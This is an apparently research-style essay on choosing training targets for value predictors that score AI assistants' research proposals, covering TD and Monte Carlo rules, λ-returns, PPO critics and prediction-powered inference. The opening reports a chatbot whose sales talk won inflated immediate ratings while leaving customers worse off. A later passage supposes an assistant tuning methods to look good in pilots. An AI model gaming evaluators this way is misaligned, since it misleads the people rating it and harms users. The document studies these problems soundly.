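The two chatbots received almost equal immediate ratings, though customers of the first did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing. Among those customers, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. Their average rating also fell by 1.09 points once the outcome was known, so their early judgments had been badly inflated. Ratings of the other chatbot barely changed, which makes them close to a martingale.

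This is good evidence against using the first impression as a target. It is weaker evidence about longer chains of judgments, because the experiment had only two stages. The hindsight rating was both the next judgment and the last one, so a supporter of next-stage targets would have chosen it too. Testing the strict view would require a judgment in between, perhaps from a customer who has unpacked the television but not yet watched it.

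Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to extend hindsight further. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, comparing two chatbots by their rewards up to N steps after the interaction misstates the difference in their true utility by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, total utility runs from 0 to 10, and the bound is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The bound shrinks quickly because discounting makes distant consequences small. But in the prompting studies the whole reward comes at the end, so hindsight that stops after the pilot could miss all of it.

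### The limits of simulated hindsight

Collecting real consequences would have been slow, and exposing people to them during training would have raised practical and ethical difficulties, so the researchers had a language model act as a "world model" that generates plausible outcomes. A developer can leave the chatbot's sales talk out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong about televisions, but its mistakes won't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain anything by causing them.

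A less accurate world model still helped. True utility was 0.12 when the Llama-2-7B chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when the larger model did. But outcomes in the shop were simple, since a purchase succeeded or failed according to a listed feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture longer, multi-stage processes, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the context.

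Simulating a replication is harder because no one yet knows whether the method works. Suppose a world model generates successful replications 60% of the time for a certain kind of proposal, when the real success rate is 40%. Even a judge who scores every simulated result perfectly will give an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so V_1 will settle at 6 instead of the ideal 4. Simulated hindsight replaces the judge's forecast with the world model's, which is an improvement if the world model forecasts better or is harder for the chatbot to influence. But the world model's output is still an estimate, so training on it is closer to bootstrapping than to waiting.

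### What waiting costs

Final judgments are few, and each is a noisy measure of how good similar proposals are on average. The outcomes of the prompting studies have a variance of 24 around the first estimate, so an average of n final judgments has an expected squared error of 24 / n if replications determine those judgments. A pilot judge with a constant bias of b points still has a squared error of b² after scoring unlimited pilots. Waiting is more accurate than relying on that judge once n exceeds 24 / b².

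| Pilot judge's bias, on the ten-point scale | Final judgments needed to match her |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 |
| 0.5 points | 96 |
| 0.2 points | 600 |

These numbers apply to one kind of proposal, and a predictor that shares what it learns across kinds would need fewer replications of each. Still, the strict view is strong when the judge is badly biased, since 24 replications are enough to outperform her. It is much weaker when the judge is good, because outperforming her takes 600 replications of similar studies, and few laboratories will ever do that many.

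Final judgments also arrive late. A laboratory that replicates two studies of one kind each month waits a year for its first verdict and another year to collect 24. If the developer replaces the assistant every six months, even the newest verdict is about a proposal from an assistant two versions old. Predicted targets also depend on old verdicts, but V_1 can at least learn from the current assistant's pilots.

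Delay also affects what product teams choose to measure. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that companies often give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically spend at least 10% more time on a platform in the long run than people with chronological feeds. An early signal can therefore help predict a later one, but time spent on a platform is not the same as a user's considered view of whether it was worthwhile.

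A less obvious problem arises when the laboratory replicates only some of its studies. Suppose that 40 of 100 studies have good pilots and 60 have bad ones, and that the laboratory replicates every study with a good pilot but only one in six with a bad pilot. The method works in 28 of the 40 replications that follow good pilots and in 2 of the 10 that follow bad ones. The Monte Carlo rule uses only these 50 replications, 30 of them successful, and sets V_1 to 6, although the correct value is 4. With predicted targets, the replications still give a value of 7 for a good pilot and 2 for a bad one. V_1 then trains on all 100 pilots and reaches 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.

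So waiting can introduce its own bias, which in this example is twice as large as the enthusiastic pilot judge's. A developer who knows the replication rates can correct this bias by counting each replicated bad pilot six times. But she often won't know the rates, because laboratories may choose what to replicate based on interest or cost and keep no record of why.

Final judgments can also be wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that people's preferences vary with time and context, which is a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. A shopper who was happy with a television in March may regret the purchase in November only because a better one has come out. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that optimizing only for survey responses is likely to fail in predictable ways, and recommends combining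 surveys with other research on users.

A faulty final judgment is a reason to prefer recorded targets only if the next judge is less biased than the last. To know whether that is true, a developer needs some evidence about U from outside the series of judgments.

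## Mixing next-stage and final judgments

Besides the next judgment or the final one, V_1 can train on an estimate two or three stages ahead, or on a weighted average of all the later estimates and the final judgment. Sutton's λ, which he varied in the random walk, sets the weights in the best-known average of this kind.

### Targets several stages ahead

An n-step target is the estimate n stages ahead, V_(t+n), or J_T if that stage is the last. One step gives the TD rule, and going all the way to the end gives the Monte Carlo rule. The λ-return averages all these targets. If D is the number of stages from t to the final judgment, then

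G_t = (1 − λ) × [V_(t+1) + λ V_(t+2) + … + λ^(D−2) V_(T−1)] + λ^(D−1) J_T.

Each estimate gets λ times the weight of the one before it, and the final judgment gets whatever weight remains.

Suppose the laboratory adds a code audit between the full results and the replication. Three judgments now come between the reading and the final one, so D = 4. With λ = 0.5, the target for V_1 on one study might be as follows.

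| Later estimate | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_2, after the pilot | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| V_3, after the full results | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| V_4, after the audit | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| J_5, after the replication | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| λ-return | 1 | | 5.125 |

The TD target would have been 7 and the Monte Carlo target 2. At λ = 0.9 the final judgment has a weight of 0.729, and the target falls to about 2.8.

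The λ-return also equals V_t plus the later TD errors, with the first multiplied by 1, the second by λ, the third by λ² and so on, which makes its variance easy to calculate. In the original study, without the audit, the expected squared revisions were 6, 4.8 and 13.2, so with ideal estimates the variance of the target for V_1 is 6 + 4.8λ² + 13.2λ⁴. If V_2 and V_3 are both one point too high, the target has a bias of 1 − λ² points, because their combined weight is 1 − λ². Averaging the target over many studies reduces the variance but not the bias.

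| λ | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error, 10 studies | Mean squared error, 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 18.5 | 1.89 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 24.0 | 2.40 | 0.24 |

Of these four values of λ, 0.5 works best with ten studies and 0.9 with 100. A higher λ works better when there are more final judgments, as long as the biases of V_2 and V_3 don't change.

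Any λ above 0 also requires some waiting. If a study has only reached its full results, the developer can stop there and give V_3 all the remaining weight, but the target then contains no final judgment.

### Why the best λ can fall during training

In practice V_2 and V_3 are learning too, and their errors may shrink. In *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, Kearns and Singh (2000) worked out how this affects the choice of target. Their learner keeps a table with one value per state and trains in phases. In each phase it receives n new trajectories from every state and replaces each state's value with the average of that state's k-step targets. Rewards can arrive at every step and lie between −1 and 1.

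Write Δ for the largest error in the table before a phase and Δ′ for the largest error after it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ′ ≤ [(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)] × √(3 log(k/δ) / n) + γ^k Δ.

The first term bounds the error from randomness in the k observed rewards, and it grows with k. The second term comes from the old table's error. It shrinks as k grows, because the old table affects the new value only through the estimate k steps ahead, which is discounted k times.

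Kearns and Singh plotted the bound for n = 3,000, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Those settings give the following limits for one-step and ten-step targets.

| Largest error before the phase | Limit after it, one-step | Limit after it, ten-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

At first the table is nearly useless, so using ten steps of real rewards reduces the error bound much faster. By the time the error is down to 0.6, the table is more reliable than nine more noisy rewards. The bounds therefore favour little bootstrapping early in training and more of it later. Any fixed k is a compromise, since a larger k makes the bound fall faster but level off at a higher error. The same pattern holds for λ. Singh and Dayan (1998), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, had already conjectured some of this based on particular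 processes.

Kearns and Singh also simulated five states in a ring. The process moved one state clockwise with probability 0.95 and otherwise stayed put, and two neighbouring states had rewards of +1 and −1. With larger values of k, the predictions again improved faster but ended up less accurate. A schedule that lowered k during training beat every fixed value they tried. But they chose the schedule using the true errors, which they could calculate only because they had designed the process. A laboratory couldn't calculate those errors, so it would have to guess when its later predictors had become good enough.

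Like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound, this one is uninformative for the prompting studies because they have no discount, but the direction of its advice is more useful. A new laboratory should train V_1 mostly on final judgments while V_2 and V_3 are still guesses, and can use V_2 and V_3 more if their errors shrink with training. A table can eventually hold the right value for every state, but a network that overrates confident prose may keep doing so, and then λ should stay high.

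### The value of λ in language-model training

Developers who train language models to solve math problems have faced the same choice. A program checks the final answer and gives the only reward. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a second network, the critic, predicts that reward after every token (a word or part of a word). The critic's predictions correspond to V_t, and the reward corresponds to J_T.

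PPO uses λ to compute both the critic's training target and the advantage. The advantage is the λ-return minus the critic's current prediction, and it determines whether training makes the policy (the model that writes the solutions) more or less likely to produce a token. Developers commonly set λ to 0.95 for both calculations.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this default failed on long solutions. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate as soon as training began. One cause was that developers usually start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete answers and gives low scores to incomplete ones. The other was that λ reduces the verdict's weight to 0.95^100, or about 0.006, over 100 tokens, so at early tokens the critic was learning almost entirely from its own predictions.

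Their remedy was to first train the critic on final rewards with the policy fixed, then use λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy. They tested it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with contexts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Training method | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| Pretrained critic, without separate λ values | 29.4% |
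| Pretrained critic, with separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. With contexts of about 16,000 tokens, the new method solved 48.8% of the problems and GRPO solved 38.9%.

The rise from 29.4% to 41.9% may not be due to the critic's Monte Carlo targets. Yuan and colleagues also tried λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, and that run scored 29.4% too. It matched the run "without separate λ values" on two of the three other measures as well. The two runs may have had the same settings, in which case the gain came from lowering the policy's λ and isn't evidence about the critic's. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 with λ = 1 for the critic and only 33% without the separate values, but that comparison doesn't show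 whether the critic's λ or the policy's mattered either.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. They kept the policy's λ at 0.99 and raised only the critic's λ, from 0.99 to 1. Training became more stable and the reward rose faster.

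In the same experiment, explained variance was a misleading measure of the critic's accuracy. With λ = 0.99, the critic soon explained nearly all the variance in its targets, but training remained unstable. The targets partly consisted of the critic's own earlier predictions, which were easy to match whether or not they were right. A laboratory that bootstraps should therefore check V_1 against final judgments, even if it has only a few.

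Most work from 2026 trains the critic on final rewards. *T1* (2026) and *Le Critique* (2026) set λ to 1 for both the critic and the policy, and *Le Critique* advises against low λ in general. *TPPO* (2026) keeps the critic's λ at 1 while varying the policy's. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) is an exception and still describes TD(λ) targets for the critic.

There is less agreement about the policy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, always with λ = 1 for the critic. PPO generally did better when each update used few solutions, because bootstrapping made the updates less noisy. In the mathematics runs, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at about 1,000 solutions per update. It only matched the most lightly bootstrapped version, which always gave the final reward at least about half the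 weight. Similarly, in the earlier table, the bias remained however many studies were averaged.

These results are strong evidence about long chains in which every attempt gets a prompt and reliable verdict. The prompting studies have shorter chains and slower verdicts. With three stages to go, λ = 0.95 still gives the final judgment a weight of 0.95², or about 0.90, whereas the same setting gave it almost no weight in the long chains that Yuan and colleagues studied. A program can check a mathematics answer almost at once, but a replication takes a year.

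### Correcting many early judgments with a few final ones

A λ-return needs a final judgment for each study it is meant to correct. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many predictions with a few real measurements, needs final judgments only for a random sample of studies. The laboratory keeps its early judgments, measures how much they differ from the final ones in the sample, and corrects the rest by the average difference.

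Suppose the laboratory wants to know the average final judgment that its assistant's proposals would receive, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has early judgments J for N proposals. For a separate random sample of n proposals it has both J and the final judgment J_T. The estimate is

average of J over the N proposals + average of (J_T − J) over the n proposals.

If the early judgments average 0.62 on the large set, and in the sample the early average is 0.60 and the final average 0.48, the estimate is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. Its expected value is E[J] + E[J_T] − E[J] = E[J_T], so the early judge's bias cancels, whatever its size. The two averages come from different proposals and are independent, so their variances add:

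Var(J) / N + Var(J_T − J) / n.

If N = 10,000, n = 100, Var(J) = 0.15 and Var(J_T − J) = 0.10, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.000015 + 0.001, or about 0.0010. If the final judgments are 0 or 1 in equal numbers, their variance is 0.25, and the average of 100 of them has a variance of 0.0025. Matching the combined estimate's variance with final judgments alone would take about 246 of them.

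Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the sample. Another million early judgments would reduce it by at most 0.000015, so a substantial improvement would require more final judgments or a better early judge.

A poor early judge can make the estimate worse. If J has the same variance but a covariance with J_T of only 0.05, then Var(J_T − J) = 0.25 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. The corrected estimate has a variance of about 0.0030, and the laboratory would have done better to ignore the early judgments. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the early judgments a weight w:

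average of J_T over the n + w × (average of J over the N − average of J over the n).

The two averages of J have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed w. Setting w to 0 leaves only the final judgments, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The variance is smallest at

w = Cov(J, J_T) / [Var(J) × (1 + n/N)].

For the poor judge, w is about 0.33, and the variance falls to 0.0023, slightly lower than with the final judgments alone. For the good judge, w is 0.99, so almost nothing changes. The laboratory has to estimate w from its own data, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in large samples this adds essentially nothing to the variance.

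The method also works with judgments made after the pilot. When all the proposals read alike, an ideal first judgment is the same for all of them and can't reduce the variance. Judgments after the pilot explain 6 of the 24 points of variance in the prompting studies, so with plenty of pilots the variance falls from 24/n to about 18/n. The gain is modest, but even a pilot judge with a constant bias can provide it without passing on her bias.

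*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently examined the original method and found its confidence intervals valid. Treating predictions as real outcomes gave invalid intervals because it estimated the wrong quantity.

The sample must be random, however. The laboratory that mostly replicated good pilots had final judgments averaging 6, when the right answer was 4. If its first judgments correctly averaged 4, the correction would wrongly raise them to 6. A sample from last year's assistant could also produce a wrong correction, since the early judge may err differently on the new assistant's proposals.

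An average correction is also too crude for ranking proposals. If the early judge overrates long proposals and underrates short ones equally, the average difference is zero and long proposals still rank too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the training loss instead. They add the loss on the large set of early judgments to the loss on the sampled final judgments, then subtract the loss on the sample's early judgments. In expectation, this equals the loss the predictor would have if every proposal had a final judgment. Their method covers linear and logistic regression, which could learn a correction for length.

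With squared error and w = 1, the V² terms cancel on the sampled proposals, leaving −2V × (J_T − J) plus a constant. A large neural network that can memorize the sample could lower this loss without limit by giving those proposals extreme values. It is probably safer to train the network on early judgments and then fit a simple correction to the sampled differences J_T − J, using a few features such as length.

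All these corrections move the estimate toward the final judge, not toward U, so any bias she has remains in it.

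## Whether the later judge knows all that the earlier one knew

The tower property requires the later judge to know everything the earlier one knew. A judge who has seen a pilot usually scores studies more accurately than one who has only read the proposals, but she can be far more accurate without meeting that requirement, so accuracy alone doesn't make her scores a good target for V_1.

The table gives the true values of four equally common kinds of study. The values depend on whether the proposal has a strong rationale and whether the pilot goes well.

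| | Good pilot | Bad pilot | Ideal estimate from the proposal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rationale | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Weak rationale | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideal estimate from the pilot alone | 9 | 1 | |

A judge who sees only the pilot has a mean squared error of 1, against 16 for the reader. Yet her scores average 5 whether a proposal's rationale is strong or weak. V_1 would therefore learn to give every proposal a 5, even though the reader could already tell strong rationales from weak ones. If the pilot judge had also read the proposals, she would score those with a strong rationale 10 or 2, averaging 6, and those with a weak one 8 or 0, averaging 4.

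Each judge partitions the studies into groups whose members the judge can't tell apart. The reader's groups are the rows of the table, and the pilot judge's are the columns, which cut across the rows. Once the pilot judge has read the proposals, each of her groups is a single cell within one row, so her partition is finer than the reader's. For the tower property to hold, "better informed" has to mean a finer partition rather than a smaller error.

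### Two noisy readings of the same value

The later judge usually lacks only part of what the earlier one knew. Let U be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The earlier judge sees x, which is U plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Half the variance of x comes from U, so her best estimate of U is x/2.

A second judge sees y, which is U plus fresh noise of the same variance, and estimates U as y/2. The first judge can't predict the fresh noise, so her best guess at both U and y is x/2. She therefore expects the second judge's estimate to be half that, x/4.

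If the second judge sees both readings, her estimate is (x + y)/3. The first judge now expects that estimate to be (x + x/2)/3 = x/2, which is her own estimate of U, as the tower property requires.

Training V_1 on the separate judge's scores therefore makes it predict x/4, when the right answer is x/2. Its mean squared error is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the right answer and 1 for ignoring x, so V_1 loses a quarter of the benefit of reading the proposal.

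A more accurate second judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a noise variance of only 1/9, she would estimate 0.9y and have a mean squared error of 0.1, but the first judge would still expect her estimate to be 0.45x. A judge who sees x and a nearly useless second reading, with a noise variance of 100, has an error of about 0.498, barely better than the first judge's, but her scores average exactly x/2.

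A developer who only wants to rank proposals might not mind, since x/4 puts them in the same order as x/2. But the order can change when the later judge knows only some of the earlier evidence. Say that U = a + b, where a is the quality of the method and b the quality of its data, and the reader knows both. The pilot judge knows a but has to infer b from a noisy pilot, so on average she gives b only half its weight. V_1 then learns a + b/2. A proposal with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 1, and one with a = 0 and b = 1.5 scores 0.75, although the second is better.

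### A chain of separate judges

Economists have studied what happens when such guesses depend on one another. John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A competitor does best by guessing what the others, who are making the same kind of guess, will pick.

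Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, showed how this can affect prices. Each trader's own expectations obey the tower property, but the average expectation across traders generally doesn't. In their simplest example, everyone knows the average value m of assets of this kind, and each trader also has a private signal of this asset's value θ. Write r for the weight that a trader gives to her signal. The average expectation of θ is then (1 − r)m + rθ. The average expectation of the average expectation, repeated k times, is

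(1 − r^k) × m + r^k × θ.

With m = 0 and r = 1/2, as in the normal example, this gives θ/2, then θ/4, then θ/8. If each day's price is the average expectation of the next day's price, a price many days before the asset pays out mostly reflects what everyone already knew. Allen and colleagues also built a fuller model in which traders hold the asset for one period and learn from past prices. In that model too, prices lean toward public information and respond slowly to changes in the asset's real value.

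A developer who trains a chain of predictors can create the same problem. In an example with six judges, each judge has her own independent reading of U, and each predictor receives only the information that the judge at its stage has. The table shows what V_1 learns from the first reading, x.

| Target for V_1 | Final judge sees only her own reading | Final judge sees all six |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgment J_2 | x/4 | x/4 |
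| Predicted judgment V_2 | x/64 | x/32 |
| Final judgment J_6 | x/4 | x/2 |

When V_1 is trained on predicted targets, it gives the proposal almost no weight. It would rely instead on information available to all the judges, such as the study's title. Giving the final judge the full record fixes the Monte Carlo target but hardly helps the chain of predicted targets, because the information still has to pass through four predictors that were not given x.

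Each judge must therefore know everything the previous one knew. If the second judge is the only one who hasn't read the proposal, and V_2 doesn't take it as input either, V_1 still falls to x/4 however much the later judges know. A λ-return recovers part of the loss because it gives some weight to the judgments after the second.

### When the origin of a case matters

Sometimes a later judge leaves out the earlier evidence because she thinks it no longer matters. A standard teaching example in reinforcement learning has eight short records and two states, A and B. One record starts in A, moves to B and ends with an outcome of 0. The other seven start in B. Six of those end with 1 and one ends with 0.

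Six of the eight visits to B led to a 1, so the TD and Monte Carlo rules both give B a value of 3/4 after repeated training. For A, the TD rule gives 3/4 because the one case that started there went to B, while the Monte Carlo rule gives 0 because that case ended in 0.

The Monte Carlo answer fits the record from A exactly, but it rests on a single case. The TD answer uses all eight cases, and it is the better forecast if B has the same value however a case reached it. Suppose A is a proposal from a new assistant and B is a good pilot. If good pilots are equally reliable evidence for every assistant, 3/4 is the sensible estimate. If the new assistant tunes its methods to do well in pilots, the true value of A is lower, and 0 may be closer.

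One failure isn't enough to show that the success rate from A is not 3/4, since a single case would fail 25% of the time even if it were. Three failures in a row would happen only about 1.6% of the time, which would be a good reason to record "good pilot, new assistant" as a separate state. The TD rule would then learn from those failures alone and give A the same value as the Monte Carlo rule.

The later judge can therefore ignore how a case arose if, once the pilot results are in, the case's origin no longer helps to predict the outcome. Ignoring the origin also lets TD learning pool data from cases that arose differently, as in the example of 100 web pages with a shared checkout. The rule for updating V_1 doesn't determine which parts of the history are safe to drop, so the developer has to decide.

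### Judges who start from different beliefs

Nested information is also not enough if the judges disagree about the odds. In the prompting example, 40% of the methods work, and pilots go well for 70% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A pilot judge might have read the proposal and know how reliable pilots are, but believe that 60% of such methods work. By Bayes' rule she would give 8.4 after a good pilot and 3.6 after a bad one, while the ideal estimates are 7 and 2.

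Good pilots really occur 40% of the time, so V_1 learns 0.4 × 8.4 + 0.6 × 3.6, or about 5.5. This is a hybrid expectation because it weights the judge's scores by the real frequencies of the pilot results, but the scores depend partly on her prior belief. It lies between the correct estimate of 4 and the 6 she would have given before the pilot.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a general result of this kind. Two people, Anne and Bob, know that they start from different beliefs. Anne expects new evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own starting estimate, and she expects stronger evidence to bring it closer still. In the simplest cases, such as normal beliefs and normal signals, she expects Bob's new estimate to be

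(1 − w) × Bob's old estimate + w × Anne's old estimate,

where w rises from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence. The general theorem needs conditions on the beliefs and on the evidence, but these hold automatically when there are only two possibilities, as when a method either works or doesn't.

For V_1, the real frequencies correspond to Anne and the judge corresponds to Bob. If pilots went well for 90% of the methods that work and only 10% of the others, V_1 would learn a value of about 4.7 instead of 5.5. A judge's mistaken starting beliefs therefore do less damage when the judge has more evidence, which is a reason to prefer later judges as targets.

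A laboratory could also ask the reader herself to forecast the next judge's score. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested such forecasts using people's real opinions on factual statements, some politically charged. Participants who shared another person's starting belief expected it not to shift on average. Those who disagreed expected the other person to move toward their own view, as the theorem predicts, but they took too little account of the new information's accuracy when predicting how far. A reader who made the same mistake would underestimate how far a decisive pilot can move a colleague who disagrees with her.

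### Trusting one's later self

Asking the same person to score a study at every stage seems an easy way to ensure that the later judge knows everything the earlier one knew. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle sets a similar standard for a single person's beliefs. Her present probability for a claim, on the assumption that her future probability for it will be n, must also be n.

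Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, rejects Reflection as a general rule because people can expect to form beliefs irrationally. A person has no reason to hold a belief now merely because she is certain she will hold it later. He cites Talbott, Maher and his own earlier work for this objection. A judge who knows that she will score 30 studies late at night, and that fatigue makes her generous, shouldn't raise today's scores to match.

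Forgetting causes trouble even if the judge reasons perfectly well. Someone who knows her password but expects to forget it within a month has no reason to doubt it today. A judge might likewise notice a flaw in a proposal but forget it by the time the results arrive a year later. In the normal example, a judge who sees x, forgets it and then sees y will report y/2. Her earlier self should expect that report to be x/4, as if the second judge were a stranger.

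People often remember a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States but can't say where he learned it, and he thinks he has good reason to keep the belief because he probably formed it reliably. In the normal example, remembering the first score would be enough, since x is twice that score. Real scores leave out much more of the evidence. A 5 could mean a dull method with a sound benchmark or a brilliant method with a suspect one, and a good pilot result on that benchmark should raise the score much more in the first case.

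Reflection can also apply to another person's judgment, and this gives a weaker condition than full nesting. The reader has to be willing to adopt the next judge's score as her own estimate if someone tells her what it is, even after taking account of everything else she knows:

E[U | I_1, J_2] = J_2.

Averaging both sides over the possible values of J_2 gives E[U | I_1] = E[J_2 | I_1], so training V_1 to predict J_2 gives the right value. The next judge doesn't need to know details that no longer matter, such as where a case came from when B means the same thing for every case. The separate judges in the normal example fail the test, because a first judge who learned that the second had reported y/2 would answer (x + y)/3, not y/2.

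This condition is stricter than the one for taking advice. Christensen imagines a device that replaces an amateur's belief about one disputed claim about fish with a professional ichthyologist's belief. He argues that using it is rational whenever the amateur has reason to think the other person is better informed. He is right about opinions the expert already holds. Once the very accurate judge has reported 0.9y, replacing x/2 with her estimate cuts the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.1. But before she has seen y, a forecast of her estimate is 0.45x, which is a worse estimate of U than x/2.

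### When values change and the evidence doesn't

So far every judge has been estimating the same U. But if a judge comes to care about different things, her score can change without new evidence.

Suppose everyone agrees that a method deserves 8 for accuracy and 2 for cost. The first judge weights the two equally. As the laboratory's priorities shift, the weight on accuracy rises to 0.6, 0.7 and finally 0.8.

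| Judgment | Weight on accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| J_1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| J_2 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| J_3 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| J_4 | 0.8 | 6.8 |

The tower property doesn't apply because each judge estimates a different quantity. With recorded targets, V_1 learns 5.6, which includes one step of the change. With either predicted targets or the Monte Carlo rule, it learns 6.8, which includes the whole change.

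Whether 6.8 is an improvement depends on why the weights changed. If the judges thought harder about what the method is for and decided that accuracy matters more, the later values are probably the ones the developer wants, and she is right to wait for them. But if accuracy has merely become fashionable, or the judges now work for a company that sells accurate and expensive models, she has no reason to train V_1 toward the new weights. In that case, recorded targets do less harm because they stop after one step.

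The overall scores look the same under either explanation, so they can't show which is right. It helps to ask whether the first judge, knowing how her values were going to change, would accept the process as a way of correcting them. This test is close to the exception that critics of Reflection make for irrational beliefs, but it is harder to apply because people disagree more about what counts as improving values than about what counts as impairing judgment.

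Developers can at least separate changed values from changed estimates of the facts by having judges score accuracy and cost separately, then combining the scores with fixed weights. In the example, the separate scores stay at 8 and 2, so the whole change must come from the weights. This works less well if the judges begin to care about something nobody scored at the start. That may have happened when reviewers of executed research ideas considered more factors than reviewers of the proposals had.

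### Keeping the information nested

The most direct fix is to give each judge the full record: the proposal, the earlier reviewers' notes, and all the data collected since. For the prompting studies, this adds about an hour of reading at each later stage. Earlier scores need some care, because a judge may copy them instead of weighing the evidence. If she copies J_1 exactly, the difference between the two scores is zero and V_1 learns nothing from it. It is probably safer for her to record her own score before seeing the others.

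The record should also cover how the assistant produced the proposal. If the assistant drafted 50 versions and submitted the one that looked best, it may have learned something while searching that no judge can see in the final text.

Some information can't go to the next judge, perhaps because it is confidential or because a laboratory wants blind review, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. A developer can keep the review blind and give the source of the idea to the predictor V_2 instead, along with the judge's score. In the normal example, a V_2 that receives x and the separate judge's y/2 can learn to answer (x + y)/3, and V_1 then learns x/2. V_2 needs sound later targets to learn this, so this method uses up some final judgments. If there are too few of them, the developer can skip the poorly informed judge and train V_1 on the scores of the next judge who has the full record.

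Final judgments can also reveal that a successor lacks information the earlier judge had. The developer subtracts the successor's score from the final judgment in each finished study and checks whether anything known at the earlier stage predicts the difference. For the judge in the opening table who saw only the pilots, the difference would average +1 for proposals with a strong rationale and −1 for those with a weak one. If the information were nested and the estimates ideal, it would average zero for both.

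If final judgments still vary as much after the pilot as they do in the prompting example, where the remaining variance is 18, the check needs about 36 finished studies of each kind before a gap of 2 points is twice its standard error. A gap could mean that the successor lacked the earlier evidence, or that it had the evidence and gave it the wrong weight. Keeping a list of what each judge saw helps to tell these apart and takes almost no effort.

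## How human judgments change as people learn more

A judge can have the full record of a study and still use it badly. She may stick to her first impression after a bad pilot, or change her judgment too much with every new result. Economists have two tests for such mistakes that use only the judgments, so a laboratory can run them without knowing how good any study was.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

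Suppose an economist forecasts next year's growth at 3.0% in January, 2.7% in February and 2.4% in March. If one of her cuts is usually followed by another, anyone who saw the February cut could have expected the March one, and she should have made both in February. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tests for this by checking whether revisions to a forecast are correlated with earlier revisions. He calls forecasts weakly efficient if they are not. Ideal estimates pass because each revision averages zero whatever came before it, which is also why the variance of the total change equals the sum of the variances of the individual revisions.

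Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. The tests probably weren't independent, since one surprise can affect many forecasts, but chance is still unlikely to explain the result. A related paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions made by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters were slow to incorporate news, perhaps because they disliked seeming inconsistent.

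Growth forecasts were still slow to respond to news decades later, according to a World Economic Forum article (2014). One theory, from the economists Mankiw and Reis, is that forecasters update their information only occasionally. If news justifies a cut from 3% to 2% and half of the remaining forecasters catch up each month, the average forecast falls to 2.5% in the first month and 2.25% in the second. According to the article, this theory probably doesn't describe forecasters well.

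A panel's average forecast can also adjust slowly even when every member updates perfectly. In the earlier normal example, the true value has mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading adds noise of variance 1. Suppose many forecasters each get a private reading every month, and the true value is 1.2. The ideal weight on the average of a forecaster's own readings is 1/2 after one month, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three. The private noise cancels across the panel, so the average forecast keeps moving in the same direction, from 0 to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9, even though no forecaster could have predicted her own next revision.

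A laboratory should therefore run the test on each judge's scores separately. If one judge has scored 100 studies three times each, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.1, so the correlation must be roughly 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts of different events to make Nordhaus's test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts.

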